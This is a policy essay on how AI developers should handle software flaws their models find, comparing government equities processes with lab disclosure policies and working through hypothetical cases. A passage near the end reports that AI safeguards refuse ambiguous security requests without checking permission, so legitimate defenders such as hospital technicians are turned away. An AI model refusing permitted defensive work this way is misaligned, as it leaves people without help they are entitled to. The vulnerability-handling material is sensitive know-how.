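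Others think the problem is bigger than the VEP. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for a coordinated national and international effort involving vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency services. That would help with repairing flaws, but someone would still have to decide which flaws intelligence agencies may keep secret.

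### Why agencies want to keep some flaws

There is still a case for retaining flaws, even though there are more of them. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in the Atlantic Council report *Crash (exploit) and burn*, treats zero-days as a strategic resource and asks whether the United States can obtain enough of them to support more cyber operations, especially against China. The report recommends increasing the supply through research programmes in the Defense Department, funding for hacking clubs and competitions, and more NSA-backed university centres. It also warns that China's offensive cyber industry already works closely with AI institutions. China would have no obligation to give up its flaws if the United States did so.

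AI may also make usable flaws scarcer, a possibility Ofonagoro (2026) describes in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*. If vendors closed four of an agency's five ways into a foreign weapons laboratory, the agency would fight much harder to keep the fifth.

These are good reasons for agencies to have some way into important targets, but weaker reasons for keeping any particular flaw for long. The Atlantic Council report concedes that governments can "almost never be sure" that a capability is theirs alone, partly because sellers may have other customers and researchers increasingly find the same flaws. Agencies also have other ways in, including public flaws that a target hasn't patched.

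The decision depends heavily on how easily an agency could replace the flaw. If a model can find another way into the laboratory in a week, the agency loses little by disclosing the first one. A foreign service with a similar model can probably find the first one too, which is another reason to disclose it. The case for secrecy is strongest when current models don't find the flaw, perhaps because it depends on rare knowledge of an industrial system, and when an important target uses the product but few hospitals do.

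Before asking to keep a flaw secret, an agency could test how easily others might find it by running the best widely available models over the same code many times, without hints. It could then report how often they found the flaw. If they found it in one run out of 20, somebody else with a modest budget could too. If they never found it, the result would be less informative, because an attacker might use better instructions or a better model. The agency would therefore need to repeat the test whenever a stronger model came out. The board would still learn more about rediscovery from this test than from RAND's 5.7%.

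Under this approach, the number of retained flaws would probably be small enough for ten agencies to discuss them properly, and most incoming flaws would never need a meeting. Healey and Daniel's concern about volume is therefore compatible with keeping a few flaws, but much harder to reconcile with keeping a large stockpile.

### Law, promise and request

The US government can influence an AI developer's disclosure decisions in several ways, but few of them are legally binding.

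| Source of influence | Status | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Binds federal agencies | It may submit flaws to Gold Eagle but doesn't have to |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Law, extended only to 30 September 2026 | Some protection from lawsuits when it shares information |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary promise | Safety teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |
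| NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research | Informal request | Pressure to comply, with no known legal penalty |

The 2015 law matters because a company that shares a flaw may worry about being sued by the vendor or accused of colluding with competitors. Gold Eagle relied on the law's protections, and the administration asked Congress to renew it for ten years. Without the law, companies would have to look for protection in contracts.

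The White House Accord dates from 29 September 2026. On 3 December, Reuters reported the deadlines that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had accepted under it. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of the deadlines is for reporting or publishing a flaw. The auditors could still help if the standards let them inspect a developer's list of unreported flaws and check who has access to it.

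Voluntary schemes can also become hard to refuse. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggested that bank regulators might eventually mention Gold Eagle in their guidance. A bank that stayed out might then have to explain why to an examiner, even though no law required it to join. AI developers who want government contracts, or early warning of new rules, also have reasons to agree to informal requests.

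President Biden previously used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump dropped the requirement. That rule covered tests of the companies' own models, so it is doubtful that the same approach could force a developer to hand over every flaw it finds in other people's software.

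Stopping publication is harder still, because US courts are very reluctant to block speech in advance, though they have occasionally done so for a security flaw. In August 2008, after Boston's transit authority sued three MIT students, a federal judge barred them from presenting weaknesses in the subway's fare cards at a hacking conference. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. Such a short delay could matter a great deal to a developer with a 30-day limit, even if the developer eventually won.

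Classification gives the government more control over publication, but under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information, it applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A flaw that a private company finds by itself would not normally qualify. That can change if the company does the work under a government contract, or if its researchers learn classified details while discussing the flaw with an agency. People with security clearances sign agreements not to reveal such details and can face prosecution if they do. The clearance rule that the NSA has reportedly proposed for sensitive cryptography work could therefore give the agency a legal say over publication that it doesn't have when a developer works alone.

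## What a private developer must decide when it runs its own process

No law or standard sets out how an AI developer should decide what to do with the flaws its models find in other people's software. A developer that sets up its own procedure (a private equities process) can borrow from the arrangements in this table. They differ most in who learns of a flaw first and whether anyone may keep it secret.

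| Case | Who decides | Default | Deadline | Who hears first | Keeping a flaw secret | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US equities process | Ten departments and agencies | Tell the vendor | None for publication | Government agencies | Allowed, with yearly review | One published count, for fiscal 2023 |
| British equities process | A panel and board led by GCHQ | Disclose | None published | Intelligence agencies | Allowed | A watchdog's conclusions |
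| China's 2021 rules | Ministries, by regulation | Report to the state | 48 hours | The industry ministry | No published rule for the state | The text of the rules |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Legislators; the product's maker reports | Report flaws under attack | 24 hours | ENISA and a national team | No duty to report flaws that nobody has exploited | No figures yet |
| Project Zero | A Google team | Publish | 90 days, falling to 30 by 2028 | The vendor | No provision for it | Dates of each report and fix |
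| Anthropic | The company | Publish | 90 days; 30 or 45 from January 2027 | The maintainer | Not mentioned | Totals and a ledger of hashes |
| OpenAI | The company, usually with the maintainer's consent | Report privately | None | The maintainer, or sometimes an agency | Not mentioned | What OpenAI announces |
| Cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 | The two labs and the US government; final say unclear | Withhold the details | None announced | The US government | Details still secret | That the weaknesses exist |
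| Gold Eagle | US agencies and CERT/CC | Get the flaw repaired | None published | The clearinghouse | Not stated | No figures at launch |

The American and British governments, which admit to keeping flaws secret, have the most elaborate procedures for deciding whether to disclose them. Anthropic and OpenAI have shorter policies. At OpenAI a security programme manager coordinates disclosures and keeps the records, but neither company's policy names anyone who can approve an exception.

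### Is such a process needed at all?

The US government needs an equities process because it both defends hospitals and spies on foreign laboratories. On one view, a company that does no spying doesn't face this conflict, so it can report every confirmed flaw to the maintainers and publish on a fixed date. Maintainers can plan around the date, outsiders can easily check whether the company kept to it, and Project Zero has shown that exceptions can be rare. A committee might make things worse, because people who meet to consider exceptions tend to grant some, and an agency that wanted a flaw kept quiet could ask the committee for an exception.

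In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such reports secret. Coopersmith replied that other maintainers facing similar floods of reports seemed to agree. If they are right, a developer could immediately publish every flaw it finds.

A developer that promises to disclose everything still has to choose what to do first. Anthropic decided which candidate flaws the outside firms would check. In the PHP case, someone decided which companies would hear about the flaw early. The labs that found weaknesses in cryptography had to decide what to do without a maintainer who could patch them. Each of these choices leaves some users exposed for longer than others. Publishing at once does too, because most users then have no patch.

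Even a prompt report adds to the work of the organisations that must fix the flaw. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found, according to Hendrix and Faler. An organisation under that much pressure has to put off some fixes to make others.

A fixed rule is the best way to handle most findings. The developer needs a panel only for cases that the rule doesn't cover or where someone wants to break it. If one report in a hundred went to the panel, a developer that sent 5,000 reports a year would have about one case a week. The panel could also be simpler than the American board, because a developer with a backlog usually gains nothing from delaying disclosure. An agency that keeps a flaw secret gets intelligence from it, so the American board needs someone to argue for disclosure.

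### Which findings go in

Anthropic says its policy covers open-source software and closed-source software it is authorised to test. OpenAI's policy also covers flaws its staff come across while using other companies' products. Both policies concern flaws the company itself discovers, so neither clearly covers a flaw that a model finds while working for a customer.

That gap matters because Anthropic's partners make most of the discoveries. A developer may also learn about secret flaws from what customers type. Stanley warned that public AI services put secret reports at risk, since maintainers now use such tools to write fixes and security advisories.

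A developer that saw the same unreported flaw in ten customers' requests would know that the flaw was no longer secret. But if the developer used information from private requests, maintainers might stop using its service and banks might stop giving it their code. The process should probably exclude flaws seen in customers' requests unless the customer hands them over. The developer could instead use its contracts to require customers who get its most capable models to report the flaws they find.

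For the developer's own findings, the difficulty is how sure it must be before a finding counts. If only confirmed flaws count, the company can keep one out of the process by never checking it. If every candidate counts, the panel will have tens of thousands of cases. The developer could log every candidate automatically and send a case to the panel only when:

- someone wants to tell another party before the maintainer, or instead of the maintainer;
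- a confirmed flaw has gone unreported for 90 days;
- nobody can fix the flaw, or many vendors must fix it together;
- a government seems to be exploiting it;
- the developer has a stake in the outcome.

Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process driven by people and trust. Software can sort the log and flag when 90 days have passed, but a person should make and sign any decision to wait longer.

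### Keeping a flaw for use

An AI developer has at least one legitimate reason to keep a flaw for its own use. To find out how dangerous a new model is, the developer needs test problems whose answers aren't in the model's training data, and unpublished flaws meet that requirement. A small, well-guarded collection of them might therefore make AI safer.

A recently patched flaw would test a model almost as well as an unpatched one, if the developer kept it out of the training data. Anthropic's Firefox test used patches, and new ones come out every day. Withholding an unpatched flaw for testing would improve the test only slightly and would put users at risk.

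An intelligence agency might also ask the developer to leave a flaw unreported for a while. This could be defensible if the flaw were the only way into a terrorist group's systems. But the developer can't check whether that is true, and a government with a real emergency can use flaws it already knows about, which its agencies are at least supposed to have reviewed.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised in its published policies never to delay a report so that someone can exploit the flaw. Such a promise would take only one sentence, and an honest company would give up very little by making it. Employees could also cite it if an agency asked them to delay a report.

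### Who votes, and who speaks for the hospitals

There are good reasons to let the employees who understand a flaw decide what to do about it, because they can meet within the hour and no one else has to learn the secret. But they all work for the same employer, and none of them runs an organization that the flaw could harm, such as a hospital.

One outside member of the panel could represent users who don't know the flaw exists. This person would need to know how hospitals and power companies update their machines. If the rest of the panel overruled this member's objection, the company would have to record its reasons for an auditor to review. A second outsider who has maintained software could tell the panel how long a fix is likely to take.

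Foreign users are harder to represent. Giving a foreign government a seat would let its intelligence service learn about flaws early, and there is no fair way to choose between India, Brazil and Germany. A private individual who has run networks abroad could, without passing anything to a government, ask whether hospitals there use the product and will get the patch on the same day as hospitals elsewhere.

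China is the most difficult case because its vendors must pass reports on to the industry ministry, which might tempt a developer not to report flaws to them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, found no evidence that China changed its disclosure policy around the launch of Mythos Preview. More independent researchers got credit for flaws in Chinese products afterwards, including flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves. Ordinary disclosure to these vendors therefore seems to be working as well as before, although the data can't show what the ministry does with the reports.

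### What seat a government gets

Officials may know that a hostile state is already using a flaw, and they can warn hospitals that would ignore an email from an AI company. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites the government to lead a real-time hub through which AI companies, cloud providers and others would share threat information and put urgent protections in place.

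But governments are also customers for these models. Elly Rostoum, writing for the policy institute CEPA, notes that the NSA reportedly uses Mythos. A vote in the developer's process would give such an agency a say in what happens to flaws it might want to exploit, while the company's foreign users would have no vote.

The company could instead notify a defensive agency such as CISA and give it a chance to comment. The agency would learn of the flaw no earlier than the maintainers. It could ask the company in writing to postpone publication until a stated date, and the panel could refuse.

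Officials may object that they can't give a classified reason to people without security clearances. The company could have one or two panel members cleared, but those members might then be unable to explain their votes or even publish what their own company had found. It would be safer to let officials request a delay without giving the reason, and to grant only a few days.

A developer that finds a weakness in a government standard has to tell the body that publishes the standard first. Doing so doesn't require telling the same government's codebreakers, though in the United States NIST would probably want the NSA's advice.

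### Conflicts of interest

When OpenAI finds a flaw, a member of its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the faulty code and, if so, alerts the relevant teams. This is sensible for a company that holds so many people's data, but it gives OpenAI a head start over other users of that code.

A developer that finds a flaw can have a long head start in protecting its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027. The American and British goal for such upgrades is the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). The advice to hurry is public, but the labs also know which of their systems are affected. For ordinary flaws, a fair rule would let the developer protect itself only after telling the maintainer, and would require it to record the dates of both steps.

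A company may also be reluctant to expose flaws in technology it promotes. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol, and that many had no fix in late November. The researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, but reported no breach of Anthropic's own systems. If Claude had found these flaws, Anthropic would have had to decide when to publicise weaknesses that embarrassed both itself and an investor.

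A developer that finds a flaw in a rival's product has an incentive to publish early and rate the flaw as severe. Listing the date of every report, as Project Zero does, is a good defence against this, because the rival can check that it got as much time as everyone else. A partner that pays for the model should get no extra time, whatever its contract says about confidentiality.

A developer that wants to keep its government contracts also has a reason to agree when an agency asks it to delay disclosing a flaw. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026 to find and patch flaws across the US government, while also rushing to stop using the company's products.

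Investors can also influence decisions about disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. Because a spectacular discovery advertises a model and a long list of unpatched flaws alarms regulators, the people responsible for sales and publicity should have no say over publication dates. Nobody who knows of an unpublished flaw should trade in the affected company's shares.

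If everyone with a stake in the decision has to miss the whole discussion, there may be nobody left who understands the flaw. People with a stake could instead explain the technical facts, answer questions and leave before the vote.

### Guarding the list and the model

Attackers have reason to steal a list of unreported flaws, and the labs are not ready to stop the most capable ones. Security reviews rated Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The scale measures how well a lab protects a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. A lab at level three can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a state.

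In its April 2026 plan, OpenAI treats disloyal or compromised employees as seriously as outside hackers. It promises to limit access to people who need it, keep records that investigators can use, and watch for unusual behaviour. These measures, meant to protect a model, would also suit a list of software flaws.

Keeping a shorter list of flaws also limits how much a thief can steal. In a steady state, the number of flaws a developer holds equals the number it confirms each day multiplied by the average wait in days. If it confirms 20 a day and each waits 200 days, it holds 4,000. Cutting the wait to 50 days reduces that to 1,000.

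Maintainers can't always accept reports that fast. When they can't, it seems better for the developer to keep looking for critical flaws in their projects and postpone the search for minor ones. If the developer stopped scanning until the maintainers caught up, there would be no list of flaws to steal, but the flaws would still exist and someone else might find them.

Deleting the list of flaws after each report protects it only from thieves who don't have the model, because someone who stole the weights could search the same code again. Customers might also ask the model for the same flaws, so the developer has to control what the model will help them do. In their joint statement on cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptographic methods.

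Such safeguards can also hinder defenders. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from disclose.io, argues that new state laws give developers another reason to refuse ambiguous security requests, but mostly give them no reason to check first whether the person has permission. A hospital technician who wants to test the hospital's own file server may get the same refusal as a criminal. Vetted access helps if small organisations can pass the vetting.

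### What an auditor should see

An auditor needs access to the scanning logs, the list of unreported flaws, the record of who opened that list, every exception and the reason for it, and every government request for delay, as well as the cases the company chose to send to the panel. With the logs, the auditor could check whether Anthropic's ledger of hashes leaves out findings that belong there.

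The company's best objection to an auditor is that each extra reader could leak information. To reduce that risk, the auditor could work at the company's offices and take nothing away, much as British inspectors visit GCHQ. The auditor wouldn't need working exploits for most of its checks.

The auditor could check a random sample instead of reading everything. Suppose it picks 60 confirmed findings from the logs and traces what happened to each one. If the company had mishandled 5% of all its findings, the chance of seeing no mishandled case in the sample would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. A clean sample would therefore be fairly good evidence against widespread neglect. But the sample would probably miss a single flaw that someone had deliberately hidden among thousands, so the auditor would also need to interview staff and protect those who complained.

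The developer could publish a yearly table showing how many flaws were found, reported and patched, the typical wait before a report, and the number of exceptions of each kind. The table should also include the number of government requests. The developer could report that number in broad ranges, as American companies already do for some secret surveillance orders.

Of the ten state bills that disclose.io reviewed, four had become law by August 2026, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and some also require audits. But most cover only catastrophic risks, typically defined as more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply and still leave thousands of ordinary flaws unreported.

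### Four ways to share out the decision

At present the company decides alone. It can act quickly, and few people need to know about the flaw. Rostoum argues that Anthropic is behaving like a regulator because it sets the terms of disclosure and access, even if it never sought that authority. Schneier objected to the same concentration of power. A company can also rewrite its own rules. OpenAI's policy gives nobody else any rights.

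Outside members on a disclosure panel would make it harder for the developer to make exceptions quietly. Meta's Oversight Board is a partial precedent, since its members come from outside the company and can overrule Meta on individual posts. But the board often takes weeks or months to decide a case, while a disclosure panel might have a day. Outside members would also depend on the company to show them the difficult cases, so they would need an auditor to check that it does.

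An independent coordinator would have no model to sell. If several labs sent it their findings, it could merge duplicates and measure how often two labs find the same flaw, which no lab can easily do by itself. Carnegie Mellon, where CERT/CC is based, has related experience. Its researchers helped build FLARE-AI, which routes reports of flaws in AI systems to the companies affected, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

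The obstacle to having one coordinator for all the labs is capacity. Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects under a 90-day limit, wrote in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams". A shared coordinator would receive far more reports and would also hold all the undisclosed flaws in one place.

Unlike the others, a government can brief its allies and order a power company to act, and in a democracy voters can remove it. But its decisions would also affect foreign hospitals, whose patients can't vote it out. The agencies that know the most about flaws also exploit them. Healey and Daniel already doubt that the American process can cope with the flaws AI will find, so it could hardly take on every lab's findings as well.

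For most flaws, the developer should decide alone under a fixed rule. When it wants to break the rule, outside members should have the deciding votes, and the developer could appoint them without waiting for a law. Once a coordinator has enough staff, it would be better suited to decide on flaws that affect many vendors. The case for letting the government decide is strongest for weaknesses in cryptography, where premature publication could do irreparable damage, but even then the decision should expire unless the government renews it.

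### An ordinary bug in a library

Four hypothetical flaws show how much the published policies cover. In the first, a researcher confirms on 4 January 2027 that a model has found a serious memory error in an image library. The developer reports it that day to the two volunteers who maintain the library.

Under Anthropic's policy, publication would be due on 3 February. The volunteers are making progress and ask for 14 more days, which moves the date to 17 February. They release a patch on 10 February, and the full technical details follow about 12 March. OpenAI would also report the flaw privately, but it would set no fixed date and would normally publish only with the volunteers' consent.

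The panel has no reason to meet. The policies cover everything except the period before the report. If the model flagged the error in September and nobody looked at it until January, no deadline applied during those four months. The log should therefore record when the model first flagged each candidate.

### Firmware that nobody maintains

The second flaw is in the built-in software of an infusion pump, a device that gives patients measured doses of a drug. The flaw lets anyone on the same network change the dose. The manufacturer went bankrupt years ago, and hospitals still have 40,000 of the pumps on their networks.

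Anthropic's policy may not apply, because the software is closed-source and the company that could have authorised the test no longer exists. If it does apply, Anthropic would turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply and publish after 30. It could adjust the date because the repair is exceptionally complex, but the policy has no provision for a flaw that will never be repaired. Since OpenAI can't reach the manufacturer, it could tell CISA or the public, but it has no rule for choosing between them.

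The panel must decide whether to name the pump and advise hospitals to disconnect it from their networks. Zorz reports that OpenAI wrote of its own plan, "Even limited details can reveal a vulnerability." Suppose attackers have a 10% yearly chance of finding the flaw if nobody mentions it, and that a warning would raise this to 60% but persuade hospitals to disconnect 70% of the pumps immediately. The table shows the number of pumps still connected multiplied by the chance that attackers have found the flaw.

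| Choice | Expected exposed pumps after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 4,000 | 16,400 |
| Name the pump and advise hospitals | 7,200 | 11,900 |

With these invented figures, silence looks better over one year but worse over five. Hospitals keep such equipment for a long time, so the panel should choose the warning. It could reduce the early danger by asking health regulators and hospital groups in several countries to spend a month contacting pump owners privately before the warning. The panel should withhold the technical details and set a date to reconsider, since some hospitals will never see the warning.

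### A protocol that every vendor uses

In the third case, the flaw is in the written rules for how file servers and computers start a connection. Every program that follows the rules has the flaw, and about 200 vendors sell such programs. Some of these vendors are rivals of the developer, and some are Chinese.

The developer could publish at once if nobody was using the protocol yet. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production.

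Since vendors use this protocol, Anthropic's policy would require it to tell the affected parties and help every maintainer before publishing, with no stated limit on how long that may take. Under its plan, OpenAI would first tell companies that can protect many others. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, recognises in its policy that some kinds of flaws are too widespread for anyone to report to each maintainer by hand. It plans to distribute fixes for such flaws automatically, but that works only when software can make the fix, and here people have to agree on new rules first.

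As with PHP, most organisations should learn of the flaw late. At the same hypothetical 0.1% weekly risk of a leak from each organisation that knows, a leak is about 91% likely if all 200 know for 12 weeks. If ten spend the first ten weeks agreeing on the repair and the other 190 are told only for the last two, the likelihood falls to 39%.

Neither company's rules settle whether Chinese vendors should be among the 190. If the panel leaves them out, those vendors' customers will have no patch on the day of publication. If it includes them, a Chinese ministry will know about the flaw for almost two weeks before publication. The panel should include them, because two weeks is a limited risk and other governments will probably have heard by then. It should also set a final deadline for publication, perhaps six months away, so that one slow vendor can't delay the others.

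### A flaw that a friendly service seems to be using

The last flaw is in a mail server. The developer's model finds it while investigating a break-in for a customer, along with signs that someone has been exploiting it. The attacker's tools resemble those of an allied country's intelligence service, and the other apparent targets are companies that supply a foreign missile programme.

When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, Anthropic aims to publish it after seven days, or 14 if the maintainers need more time, and OpenAI may publish without the vendor's consent. Read literally, both policies apply equally whether the attacker is an ally or a criminal gang, although Anthropic could delay publication under its exception for a "compelling security-related reason."

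Google has faced this choice. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that its security teams had exposed and shut down a hacking campaign that turned out to be a Western government's counterterrorism operation. Some employees thought counterterrorism missions should be off limits, while others thought Google had a duty to protect its users whoever the attacker was.

If the company closes the flaw, the ally could lose valuable intelligence about the missiles, and nobody in the company can judge how much. But the company can't be sure who the attacker is. A Chinese group was using versions of NSA tools a year before the leak that made them public, so familiar tools are weak evidence of who is using them. The customer whose network the intruder entered also deserves to know.

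The developer should tell the vendor immediately, without asking any government's permission. The panel can then decide what to say in public. It could describe the flaw but leave out the targets and the likely attacker, because users don't need those facts to protect themselves. If an agency asks for a few more days before publication, the panel can consider the request without anyone who works on government contracts present. The service would still have time to find another way in before the patch comes out, and longer on targets that are slow to install it.
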